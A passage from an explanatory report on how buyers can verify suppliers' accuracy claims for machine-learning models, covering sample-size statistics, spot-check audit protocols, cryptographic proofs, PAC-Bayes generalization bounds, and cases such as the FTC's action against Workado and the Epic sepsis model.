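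Zhang and colleagues also found that the best scores for a given amount of initial training stayed fairly stable over time on four of six tests, while scores in mathematics kept rising. Much of the progress at a fixed size may therefore come from training small models for longer.

Progress also depends on the task. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. If the densing law applied to such facts, scores at a fixed model size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, the rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

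Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan rechecked this work in a LessWrong post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong and rejected Li's estimates of commercial models' sizes, but the result for fixed sizes held in all their checks. They also call the densing law paper "very suspect" without giving reasons, though they agree that reasoning and coding test scores have improved at a fixed model size.

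Specialized tests give mixed results. On *AssayBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, scores improved across successive Qwen models with about 8 billion weights. *CyberCertBench* (2026) reports large gains on cybersecurity exam questions for models with 14 to 32 billion weights. But *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026), which tests how well models predict the next step in a business process, found no consistent advantage for Qwen-3 models over much older GPT-2 models of similar size.

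On reasoning tasks, then, a buyer who concluded that no better small model was possible because none existed yet would often have been wrong within months. The lack of progress on obscure facts doesn't prove that small models are near-optimal either. Li cites estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight. A 16-bit weight can hold up to 16, so storage capacity alone doesn't rule out a network of the same size that remembers several times as much.

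## Testing a claim of 80 percent accuracy with the buyer's own data

A buyer who can't find out whether the million-dollar model is near-optimal can still test the claim that it is 80 percent accurate. In Shafer's example, the seller measured that figure on its own validation set. If the seller tried many models and picked the one that did best on that set, the figure is probably too high. The buyer therefore collects new examples, labels them, and counts how many the model gets right.

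By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured accuracy is within t of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²).

Estimating accuracy to within two percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes about 4,600 labeled examples, whatever the size of the network. At ten seconds per label, that is about 13 hours of work. Estimating it to within one point takes about 18,400 examples, and to within half a point about 74,000.

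Hoeffding's inequality allows for any true accuracy, including 50 percent, where chance variation is greatest. An exact binomial interval uses the observed count and is usually narrower. Suppose the model is right on 3,690 of 4,612 examples. The lower end of the interval is the accuracy at which the model would have a 2.5 percent chance of getting at least 3,690 right, and the upper end is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of getting at most 3,690 right. The interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of 80 percent. About 1,600 examples are enough for two points of precision at this accuracy.

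The reduction in examples needed is greatest for models that make almost no errors. A model with error rate p gets n examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. If the model gets 1,000 examples right without an error, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is at most 0.3 percent. Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 150,000 examples for that precision. A single error in the 1,000 examples raises the limit to about 0.47 percent.

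### Stopping early

These calculations assume that the buyer chooses n in advance. A buyer who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look decisive is more likely to reach a wrong conclusion by chance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measures this effect by simulating six equally good models and checking the results 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5 percent were wrong in 30 to 51 percent of runs, while a test designed for repeated checks was wrong in 1.6 percent.

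To correct for repeated looks, the buyer can simply divide the permitted error among them. Suppose the buyer looks after 250 examples, then 500, 1,000 and so on, and allows an error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th look. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however long the test runs. The buyer stops when the whole interval lies above or below the lowest acceptable accuracy. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stopping rule of this kind to decide whether a language model's rate of made-up answers is acceptable.

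If the buyer requires at least 78 percent accuracy, a model with a true accuracy of 65 percent will usually fail at the first check, after 250 examples. A model with 70 percent will usually fail after 500 or 1,000, but one with 80 percent will typically need 8,000 or 16,000 examples to pass. Early stopping saves work on bad models but adds work on borderline ones, so it is most useful when a buyer has many candidates. *Rank Confidence Sequences* reports that deciding which of 395 language models belonged in the top three on a standard knowledge test took 6.2 percent of the full evaluation, because most of them were far from the top.

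The buyer can save more labels by using another model to predict which questions will be informative. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that intervals from such methods are generally not valid if the buyer also chooses when to stop testing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses predictions to help choose questions and gives an interval that is valid whenever the buyer stops.

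### Letting the supplier do most of the labelling

If labels are expensive, the supplier can provide most of them. The buyer hides a few labelled examples in a shuffled list of inputs and asks the supplier to label the whole list. If the supplier labels the hidden examples correctly, the buyer uses the supplier's labels to score the model. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this method to verify near-optimality, but it also works for accuracy. According to Canetti and colleagues, keeping the error to at most η takes on the order of 1/η² unlabelled inputs and 1/η hidden labels.

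About 22,000 inputs and 370 hidden labels are enough to measure the accuracy to within two percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The accuracy on the sample differs from the true accuracy by more than one point with probability at most 2.5 percent, and a supplier who mislabels more than 1 percent of the list passes all 370 checks with probability at most 2.5 percent. The buyer spends about one hour labelling instead of 13.

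In another version, a public source of random inputs replaces the buyer's list. The supplier publishes its labels once, and anyone can check them later by labelling a few hundred inputs picked at random. This suits a supplier with many customers, but each customer must be able to correctly label inputs it didn't collect.

### Checking the supplier's own evaluation

Couteau and colleagues generalize this approach to any evaluation in which drawing an input, running the model and judging its output require different amounts of resources. Hospitals, for example, may have plenty of scans but few radiologists with time to assess the model's answers. The supplier does the whole evaluation and the buyer repeats a small part of it.

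The amount of work depends on a tolerance g, the gap between the results that must pass and those that must fail. Suppose a supplier who claims 80 percent should pass if the true accuracy is within 1 point of that, and fail if it is more than 3 points away. The gap is 2 points, so g = 0.02. The simplest protocol, based on spot checks, can then run as follows:

1. The buyer draws about 88,000 fresh inputs and sends them to the supplier.
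2. The supplier runs the model on all of them and returns a verdict, right or wrong, for each.
3. The buyer rejects unless between 78.5 and 81.5 percent of the verdicts are "right".
4. The buyer picks 370 verdicts at random, runs the model on those inputs, judges the outputs and rejects if any verdict was false.

The model's accuracy on the 88,000 inputs is within half a percentage point of its true accuracy with probability at least 97.5 percent. When it is, a model with true accuracy below 77 percent is right on fewer than 77.5 percent of the inputs. To report 78.5 percent, the supplier would have to falsify more than 1 percent of the verdicts, and the probability that 370 random checks miss all of these is below 2.5 percent. An honest supplier fails only if the sample is unrepresentative.

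Without the supplier, the buyer would need 18,400 examples for the same guarantee and would have to judge them all. The protocol reduces the buyer's judging by a factor of 50 but needs nearly five times as many inputs. In general, the buyer draws on the order of 1/g² inputs and judges on the order of 1/g, while the supplier judges on the order of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues also give protocols in which the supplier sends much less than a full list of verdicts. This saves little here because the buyer must still send every input.

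The buyer still needs on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs because a supplier can lie consistently. If a model is right 75 percent of the time, a dishonest supplier can send the same messages an honest one would send if the figure were 79 percent. Only the buyer's own sample can then expose the lie, and distinguishing two such rates takes on the order of 1/g² observations. This expression describes how the required number of inputs grows as g shrinks, not the exact number. For the example with g = 0.02, the minimum that Couteau and colleagues prove is only about 170 inputs. For claims of near-perfect accuracy, on the order of 1/g trials without an error are enough.

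### Inputs from a public generator

The buyer can avoid drawing a large sample if the inputs come from a public program that turns random numbers into test cases. A short seed then describes the whole list of 88,000 inputs, and the buyer generates only the 370 it wants to check.

The supplier can also evaluate the model once for all auditors. In the arrangement Couteau and colleagues describe, the parties first fix the model, the generator and the criteria. A later public event that nobody can control, such as a lottery draw, determines the random numbers. The supplier evaluates the model on the resulting inputs, and any number of auditors can make their own spot checks. Testing ten criteria instead of one raises the number of inputs only from 88,000 to about 134,000. The lottery can determine the inputs, but each auditor has to keep its choice of spot checks secret until the supplier has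 stated its results.

The result holds only for generated inputs, which may differ from real ones. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between the two sources, the model's accuracy differs by at most τ. For example, if τ is 2 points, a model certified at 80 percent is at least 78 percent accurate on real inputs, apart from the test's own tolerance. But the protocols don't measure τ, and establishing it may itself require a large sample of real inputs.

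The guarantee is much weaker for small groups, which generators often represent badly. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated inputs, the bound on the difference is 2τ/(β − τ). If β is 10 percent and τ is 2 points, the accuracy for that group could be off by up to 50 points.

### When the two judges disagree

Spot checks, like comparing labels, work poorly when the verdicts are matters of opinion, because even rare disagreements lead the buyer to reject an honest supplier. Couteau and colleagues therefore let the buyer count disagreements instead of rejecting at the first one. The supplier states the total number of "right" verdicts for the whole sample, then repeatedly splits the sample in half and states a total for each half, much as the suppliers do in refereed learning. Here the buyer picks at random which half to follow until a single input remains, then judges that input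 and notes whether the supplier's figure for it matches. If the original total puts the average 2 percentage points higher than the buyer's judge would, this procedure finds a disagreement at least 2 percent of the time, however the supplier spreads the false figures.

Suppose the buyer's and the supplier's judges disagree on one output in 200. In the example with g = 0.02, an honest supplier produces a disagreement in about 0.5 percent of rounds, while a supplier who should fail produces one in about 1.5 percent or more. The buyer repeats the procedure and sets the cut-off at 1 percent. With the constants in the proof, this takes about 26,000 judgements and 1.75 million inputs. A buyer working alone would need about 74,000 judgements for the same guarantee, so the reduction is much smaller than when the judges always agree.

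The method gives no guarantee once the average disagreement reaches half of the gap g. If people differ on 5 percent of outputs, which is plausible for questions of harm or offence, g has to exceed 10 points. The buyer also has to know an upper limit on the disagreement beforehand, because the protocol doesn't verify one. A version for graded scores ignores small differences. In one example from Couteau and colleagues, where two judges never differ by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this version needs about twenty times fewer judgements.

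### What else the buyer can test

The same protocols apply to any property that depends on how often something happens. The table lists the main properties that Couteau and colleagues cover.

| Property | What the buyer counts | Number of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers | 1 |
| Harmful or useful outputs | Outputs that a judge puts in that category | 1 |
| Average robustness | Answers that change when the input changes slightly | 1 |
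| Calibration at one confidence level | Cases with that stated confidence, and those among them with the label 1 | 2 |
| Equal shares of positive answers in two groups | Members of each group, and those who get a positive answer | 4 |
| Equal error rates in two groups | The same counts, separately for each true label | 8 |

The buyer can also test a claim about an average rating this way. For a rating from 0 to 10, the buyer draws a random whole number from 1 to 10 for each output and counts how often the rating is at least that number. The expected frequency is one tenth of the average rating.

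Comparing accuracy between groups requires a much larger sample when one group is small. Suppose 5 percent of patients belong to a group. The group's accuracy is the share of all patients who are in the group and correctly classified, divided by 0.05, so an error of 0.1 points in that share becomes an error of 2 points in the group's accuracy. Reducing g from 2 points to 0.1 multiplies the required sample by 400. The buyer can avoid this by drawing patients directly from the group, if that is possible.

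### Fixing the model before drawing the examples

All of these tests assume that the model does not depend on the test examples. A supplier who knows the examples in advance can deliver a model that does well on them and badly on everything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically were at least partly open to this problem. The cryptography was sound, but it certified only the model's score on a particular dataset.

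The supplier must publish a commitment to the model before the auditor draws fresh examples, and then prove the model's score on them. Suppose the supplier claims an error rate of at most 20 percent, and the auditor accepts a measured error rate of up to 22 percent on 10,000 examples. A model that meets the claim passes with probability at least 99.9 percent, and a model whose true error rate exceeds 24 percent fails with probability at least 99.9 percent. With 40,000 examples, the 22 percent limit drops to 21 percent and the 24 percent limit drops to 22 percent.

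If the supplier hands over the model, the buyer only has to store the file before collecting the examples. Cryptography is needed when the supplier keeps the weights secret and runs the model on its own computers, because it could use a better model for the test than for everyday service. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can show that the model it committed to produced the stated score, and it can later prove to customers that the same model produced their answers.

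Liang and colleagues built most of the components of such a proof for language models. Proving the main operations on a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times cover operations measured separately, so a complete proof would take longer. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole-number form, and this copy may score slightly differently from the original.

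At 131 seconds per text, proving the outputs for 10,000 texts one after another would take about 15 days. The supplier could instead use spot checks, reporting verdicts for all 88,000 inputs but proving only the 370 outputs that the buyer selects, which would take 13 to 14 hours.

Other properties need their own proofs. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) gives one for calibration. The proof groups a committed model's predictions on a reference dataset by confidence and alerts the auditor if confidence and accuracy differ too much.

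### Examples, labels and repeated tests

The sample-size formulas also require independent examples. If a hospital tests the model on 4,612 scans from 461 patients, about ten each, and the model is either right or wrong on all of a given patient's scans, the test is only as informative as 461 independent examples. It then estimates accuracy to within 6.3 percentage points instead of 2. The hospital can avoid this by using one scan per patient. It should also use scans taken after delivery, in case the supplier trained the model on the hospital's archive.

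For tests that may stop early, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that the examples should come in random order and that the model shouldn't change during the test. If the easy cases come first, an early stop will make the model look more accurate than it is.

The examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose the test shows 80 percent accuracy, but a new scanner later supplies 10 percent of the scans and the model gets all of those wrong. Overall accuracy falls to 72 percent, and a larger sample from the old scanners would not have revealed the problem. The buyer needs a new sample whenever the source of the inputs changes.

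Wrong labels cause an error that more examples can't reduce. If 3 percent of the labels are wrong and the measured accuracy is 80 percent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 77 to 83 percent, even before allowing for chance. The buyer can estimate the share of wrong labels by having a more reliable source recheck a random subset. If 300 rechecked labels are all correct, the share is probably below 1 percent.

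A test set loses its value as the supplier learns about it. When the supplier runs the model itself, it sees every input, so the buyer should use each test set only once. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on public test data or reuses data that the supplier has largely seen.

A buyer who runs the models privately can reuse a test set to a limited extent. If the buyer answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, the supplier learns from each failure only that it has to try again, so its attempts are the same as if it had prepared them all in advance. To measure accuracy to within two percentage points across 100 attempts, the buyer needs about 10,400 examples, compared with the 4,600 needed for one. If the buyer reports exact scores, the supplier can use them to tune the next model to the test set, so the buyer needs fresh examples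 for each new version.

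## Accuracy bounds computed from the training data

A supplier can also give an upper limit on a network's loss without using test examples. A generalization bound does this by adding a penalty for the model's complexity to its loss on the training data. The penalty is needed because large networks can fit even random labels, so a low training loss alone doesn't show that a network will perform well on new data. Most bounds that give meaningful numbers for real networks measure complexity by the length of the shortest available description of the trained model.

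### Why a short description limits overfitting

Suppose the parties fix a code before anyone draws the training data. The code assigns each model h a string of K(h) bits, and no model's string begins with another model's string. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all models is at most 1.

Let L_S(h) be the share of the n training examples that h mislabels. For a model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that L(h) exceeds L_S(h) by more than t to exp(−2nt²). But the supplier picks the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every model at once. We therefore give each model its own share of the permitted error probability, δ·2^(−K(h)). These shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to the model's share and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

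L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((K(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The bound covers all the models the supplier could have found, so it holds however the supplier searched and whether or not the supplier was honest about the search.

With 60,000 images of digits and δ = 0.05, bounding the gap between training loss and true loss at five percentage points limits the network's description to about 430 bits, or about 27 weights of 16 bits each. With a billion independent samples, a description of 3.2 million bits, or 200,000 such weights, gives a bound of about 3.3 points. A code that uses 16 bits for each of a million weights describes every network in 16 million bits, so a bound of one point requires 55 billion examples. A tighter bound from the same data requires a code that gives short descriptions to the networks that training produces.

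### Prior, posterior and divergence

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, replace the code with a probability distribution P over models, called the prior. The supplier must fix P before seeing the data. Nobody has to believe in it, since the bound holds for any P and a poor choice only makes it loose. After training, the supplier chooses a second distribution Q, the posterior, and makes each prediction with a network drawn at random from Q. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks drawn from Q. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

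L(Q) ≤ L_S(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))),

where L(Q) and L_S(Q) are the average true loss and average training loss of networks drawn from Q.

If Q always picks the same model and P(h) = 2^(−K(h)), the divergence is K(h)·ln 2, and the result is almost the same as the simple bound. Randomness can lower the penalty. Suppose 1,024 networks, each with a 430-bit description, fit the data equally well, and Q picks each with equal probability. The divergence then corresponds to 420 bits, because nobody has to specify which of the 1,024 to use. The reduction can be large for trained networks, because they often perform about equally well after small changes to their weights.

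### Digits and photographs

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first meaningful bounds for trained networks with far more weights than training examples. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights and learned to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 on 55,000 images. The prior was a bell-shaped distribution centred on the random starting weights. The posterior started centred on the trained weights, and an optimizer then adjusted its centre and its spread in each direction to minimize the bound.

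The certified losses were between 16 and 22 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The randomized networks, which draw new weights for every prediction, erred on about 3 percent of test images. For a network trained on random labels, the bound exceeded 100 percent, as it should when a network has only memorized its training data. The certificates cover only the randomized networks, not the original trained networks, which erred on less than 2 percent of test images.

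Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, bounded the error on a much harder task, sorting 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes. They removed two-thirds of a small network's weights and rounded the rest to a short list of values, which reduced it from 5.9 megabytes to 452 kilobytes. Allowing for its tolerance to noise in the weights brought the effective size down to 350 kilobytes. The square-root formula would still have given a bound above 100 percent, but a sharper version of PAC-Bayes gave 96.5 percent. Random guessing is wrong 99.9 percent of the time, so the bound confirms that the network learned something. But the pruned network erred on only about 40 percent of validation photographs, and the bound is too loose to be of much use to a buyer deciding on a purchase.

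In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues shortened the descriptions by restricting the training. They wrote the weights as θ₀ + P·w, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of adjustable numbers. Only w needs to be described, and they also rounded its entries to a few values. Their best digit classifier fits in 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.2 for Zhou and colleagues. The table gives the error rates they certified with 95 percent confidence for three kinds of prior.

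| Images | Guessing | Prior fixed before training | Prior from another dataset | Prior from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

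Lotfi and colleagues show that the method in the last column, whose results look far better than the others, is close to an ordinary held-out test. The supplier trains a network on one part of the data, centres the prior on that network, and computes the bound on the other part. If the network then hardly changes, the divergence is nearly zero, and the bound is essentially the network's error rate on examples it never trained on, plus Hoeffding's allowance for chance. The held-out test matched or beat the bounds that earlier researchers had obtained with such priors.

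All the bounds in the table are for the compressed networks. A supplier could deliver a compressed network so that the certificate covers the delivered model, but restricting and rounding the weights usually reduces accuracy.

### Text, where tokens depend on one another

The formulas so far assume independent examples, but tokens in the same document are not independent. Suppose the training data consists of a million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If only the documents are independent, n falls from a billion to a million, and the gap for a description of 3.2 million bits grows from 3.3 points to more than 100.

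The first of two solutions that Lotfi and colleagues tried in 2024 was to count documents. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes their compression method, SubLoRA, as a hybrid of random subspaces and low-rank adaptation. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) says the bounds were meaningful but required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

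The second solution counts tokens. It keeps every passage of the training text fixed and bounds how well the model would predict a newly drawn next token after each one. The differences between the expected and actual losses form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each has an average of zero given everything before it. Inequalities similar to Hoeffding's hold for such sequences even when the terms are not independent. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers new continuations of passages in the training text but not new passages.

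Finzi and colleagues sharpened this approach and applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. (They left out the largest model because it didn't survive the rounding of its weights.) Let C be the length of the model's description per training token, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Let V be the number of different tokens, and Σ a measure of how much the loss varies from token to token. The expected loss then exceeds the training loss by at most

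C·ln V + √(2C) + Σ·√C + (the loss added by rounding).

In their typical example, the model has 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, which makes C about 1/9. The gap is about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of 14 percent on the training text, and the bound guarantees about 2 percent. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give it 0.002 percent.

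The term √(2C) accounts for smoothing the model's predictions. A single token to which the model gives almost no probability can cause an enormous loss, so a bound requires a limit on the worst-case loss. Finzi and colleagues therefore mix a uniform distribution over tokens into every prediction, with a weight of about 10 percent in this example. Their certificate covers a model with rounded weights and smoothed predictions, which people would not choose for generating text.

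*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the description by encoding the training run instead of the weights. A student network generates numbered candidate texts from a public random seed. A teacher network, trained on real data, picks one of them, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the seed and the list of chosen numbers can rebuild the student. When the two networks nearly agree, the teacher usually picks one of the first candidates, whose number takes few bits to encode.

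The resulting descriptions need about 1 bit per weight for models trained with 20 tokens per weight. In the formula above, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 reduces the gap from about 2.1 nats to about 0.7. Larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss, so having more weights need not weaken this kind of bound.

The bound covers the student, again with smoothed predictions, and not the teacher. It is also hard to use as a certificate in practice. The number of attempts needed to find the right candidate can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to record the choice, so Qiu and colleagues estimate the length of the description without producing it. This is enough for the theorem, which requires only that the description exist. To check the length, a verifier would have to repeat the estimate, which requires the training data and about 2.3 times as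 much computation as ordinary training. The supplier could produce an actual description by encoding the text in smaller blocks, but it would take more bits.

### Describing only the fine-tuning

If the buyer already has the base model, the supplier only has to describe what fine-tuning changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each field had between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems. They then trained a student model to imitate the result, using an update with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values.

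Language models choose their words partly at random, which adds a second source of chance. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of each problem, so the answer becomes a fixed function of both. With 64 answers per problem, this randomness adds almost nothing to the gap.

The certified accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Except on database queries, the penalty for the update's complexity was 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to an update that can be described in about a kilobyte. The student kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy of the model it imitated, which has no certificate.

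The base model serves as the prior here, so its developer must not have trained it on the same problems. This is hard to confirm because many of the problems come from public collections that are older than the model.

### Extending a bound to the delivered network

A certificate for a compressed model can also say something about the original. Suppose a supplier delivers a network h and has a bound for a compressed version g. Wherever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so

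L(h) ≤ L(g) + (the share of inputs on which h and g disagree).

The buyer can measure how often g and the delivered network disagree on fresh inputs without any labels. If g has a certified loss of 12 percent and they disagree on 3 percent of inputs, the delivered network's loss is at most 15 percent, plus a small margin for sampling error. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) credits Bazinet and colleagues with turning this idea into a general method. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method for language models. Its substitute model uses a limited number of features from a fixed pool, and the bound adds the measured difference in loss between the substitute and the original.

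The extra term can only raise the limit, so the delivered network's certificate is never better than its substitute's, even if the delivered network is much more accurate. Recent bounds of other kinds are also well above the measured error. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports certificates of 8.8 to 9.4 percent for deep convolutional networks that erred on 0.8 to 1.0 percent of unseen images.

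### What the verifier has to trust

A verifier with the data, the code and the compressed model can check most of a certificate directly by decoding the description, counting the bits, running the model on the training data and evaluating the formula. If the data are confidential, a cryptographic proof can establish the training loss on data the supplier has committed to. But the formula also depends on two facts about the past that the verifier cannot confirm by any calculation on the finished model.

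One assumption behind the bound is that the training examples are a fair sample from the buyer's distribution. Suppose a supplier collects 75,000 images, trains a 430-bit model that mislabels 20 percent of them, and deletes those 15,000 images. The model makes no errors on the remaining 60,000, so the formula gives an upper bound of 5 percent on its loss. The arithmetic is correct, but the remaining images are not a fair sample. An honest supplier can cause a similar problem by collecting scans at one hospital and selling the model to another, since the bound applies only to the first hospital's distribution.

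The bound also requires that the supplier fixed the code or prior before seeing the data. A supplier who writes the code after training can give the finished network a one-bit description and put all of its weights into the decoder. With 60,000 examples, the formula then limits the gap to about half a percentage point for a network of any size. A supplier can cheat in the same way with the prior that Dziugaite and Roy used, by falsely claiming that training began close to where it ended.

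Small choices made after seeing the data loosen the bound only slightly if the description includes them, but can invalidate it if they are left out. A supplier who tries 1,000 combinations of architecture and rounding method, each specified in advance, needs about 10 extra bits to identify the one it used.

The buyer can remove both doubts by publishing the code and then drawing its own training data. A neutral body could do the same for a whole industry. Proof of when a supplier committed to a code is also useful, but only if the buyer knows the data came later.

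### A held-out test with the same confidence

A buyer who can draw a fair sample could withhold part of it from the supplier. Because the model doesn't depend on the withheld examples, the description term disappears and the gap is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of withheld examples. At 95 percent confidence, 600 withheld examples give a gap of five points, the same as 60,000 training examples with a 430-bit model. About 1,350 withheld examples match the 3.3-point gap obtained from a billion training samples and a description of 3.2 million bits. The test also applies to the delivered network without compressing, randomizing or smoothing it.

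The same comparison applies to fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues prove that their complexity penalty vanishes on data that played no part in choosing the model. They estimated the training accuracy from 4,096 problems. With the same number of fresh problems, the certified accuracy would be about 2 points below the measured accuracy, compared with 6 to 11 points below under their bound.

Training-data bounds help little even when labels are so scarce that the supplier needs all of them for training. With only 1,000 examples, a gap of five points allows a description of less than 3 bits, which is enough to choose among about seven models. When examples are plentiful, the supplier can hold back a few hundred for testing with almost no effect on training.

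The bounds are more useful when many suppliers have to work with the same data. A training-data bound holds for every model in the code at once, even if all the suppliers have seen every example, whereas a secret test set becomes less reliable as suppliers learn about it. A neutral body could publish a large, fairly drawn dataset together with a code, and any number of suppliers could use them to certify compact models. The same bound covers a test set that a buyer reuses for 100 attempts, where identifying one attempt takes about 7 bits. If a supplier fine-tunes its model on a test set it has already seen, the bound still limits how far the model's accuracy on that set can exceed its true accuracy, as long as the update has a short description.

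Researchers mostly compute these bounds to explain why networks that could memorize their training data usually don't. For that purpose, how a bound changes can matter more than its value. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the networks that fitted them no longer had short descriptions, and the bound rose to 100 percent.

Even a perfectly tight bound would give only an upper limit on L(h). The training loss and description length of one network contain no information about how low the loss could be with different weights, so L(H) could be anywhere between zero and L(h). As with counting errors, the bound can confirm near-optimality only when the certified loss is below the buyer's tolerance. None of the certificates for image classifiers described here would be low enough for a tolerance of one percentage point.

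## Accuracy claims that outsiders put to the test

A supplier's accuracy figure can mislead buyers even if the supplier calculated it correctly. The supplier may have tested a different version of the system, or used inputs unlike the buyers' own, labels that buyers would dispute, or tasks that matter little to them. Outsiders who tested commercial AI systems have found each of these problems.

### A text detector and the wrong kind of text

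Workado, a US company, sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company advertised more than 98 percent accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, issued a complaint in April 2025. The FTC cited independent tests in which the tool was right on only 53 percent of general-purpose content.

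The problem was the kind of text the detector could classify. Workado had advertised that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material, but the FTC alleged that it was effective only on academic writing. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Workado hadn't built or trained the model itself and hadn't checked its accuracy on marketing copy and other plain text of the kind its customers submitted.

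Summaries of the complaint differ on what the 53 percent measures. The FTC's press release calls it the accuracy on general-purpose content, while Truth in Advertising and the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025) describe it as performance on AI-written text. A detector that is right on 53 percent of an even mixture of human and AI texts is little better than guessing. But a detector that recognizes 53 percent of AI texts and wrongly flags only 1 percent of human ones is right on 76 percent of the same mixture, which is still far below 98 percent.

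A customer could have exposed a gap this large by testing the detector on 20 texts of known origin. A detector with 98 percent accuracy would get 15 or fewer right in less than one in 20,000 such tests, while one with 53 percent accuracy would do so in about 99 percent of them.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the order became final on August 28, 2025. The FTC explains that the order forbids Workado to make claims about a detector's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires the company to keep that evidence.

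Proof that the detector was near-optimal wouldn't have protected customers. The detector could have been the best model of its size for scholarly abstracts and still have failed on blog posts. Even proof that it was near-optimal for blog posts would have been of little use, because a tool that is right about half the time isn't worth buying, even if no better one is possible.

### A hospital alarm and the definition of sepsis

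Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies electronic health record software with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Epic had reported that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against the records of more than 38,000 hospitalizations and found that it did so only 63 percent of the time.

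Patient Safety Solutions reports that, at the alarm setting tested, the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and raised no alarm for 83 percent of the other patients. About 7 percent of the hospitalizations involved sepsis. Per 1,000 hospitalizations, the alarm would therefore catch 23 of 70 sepsis cases and go off falsely for 158 other patients, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

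Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about labels, so a larger sample wouldn't have settled it. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher calls Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Timing matters because an alarm that sounds after doctors have begun treatment may count as a correct prediction but doesn't help the patient.

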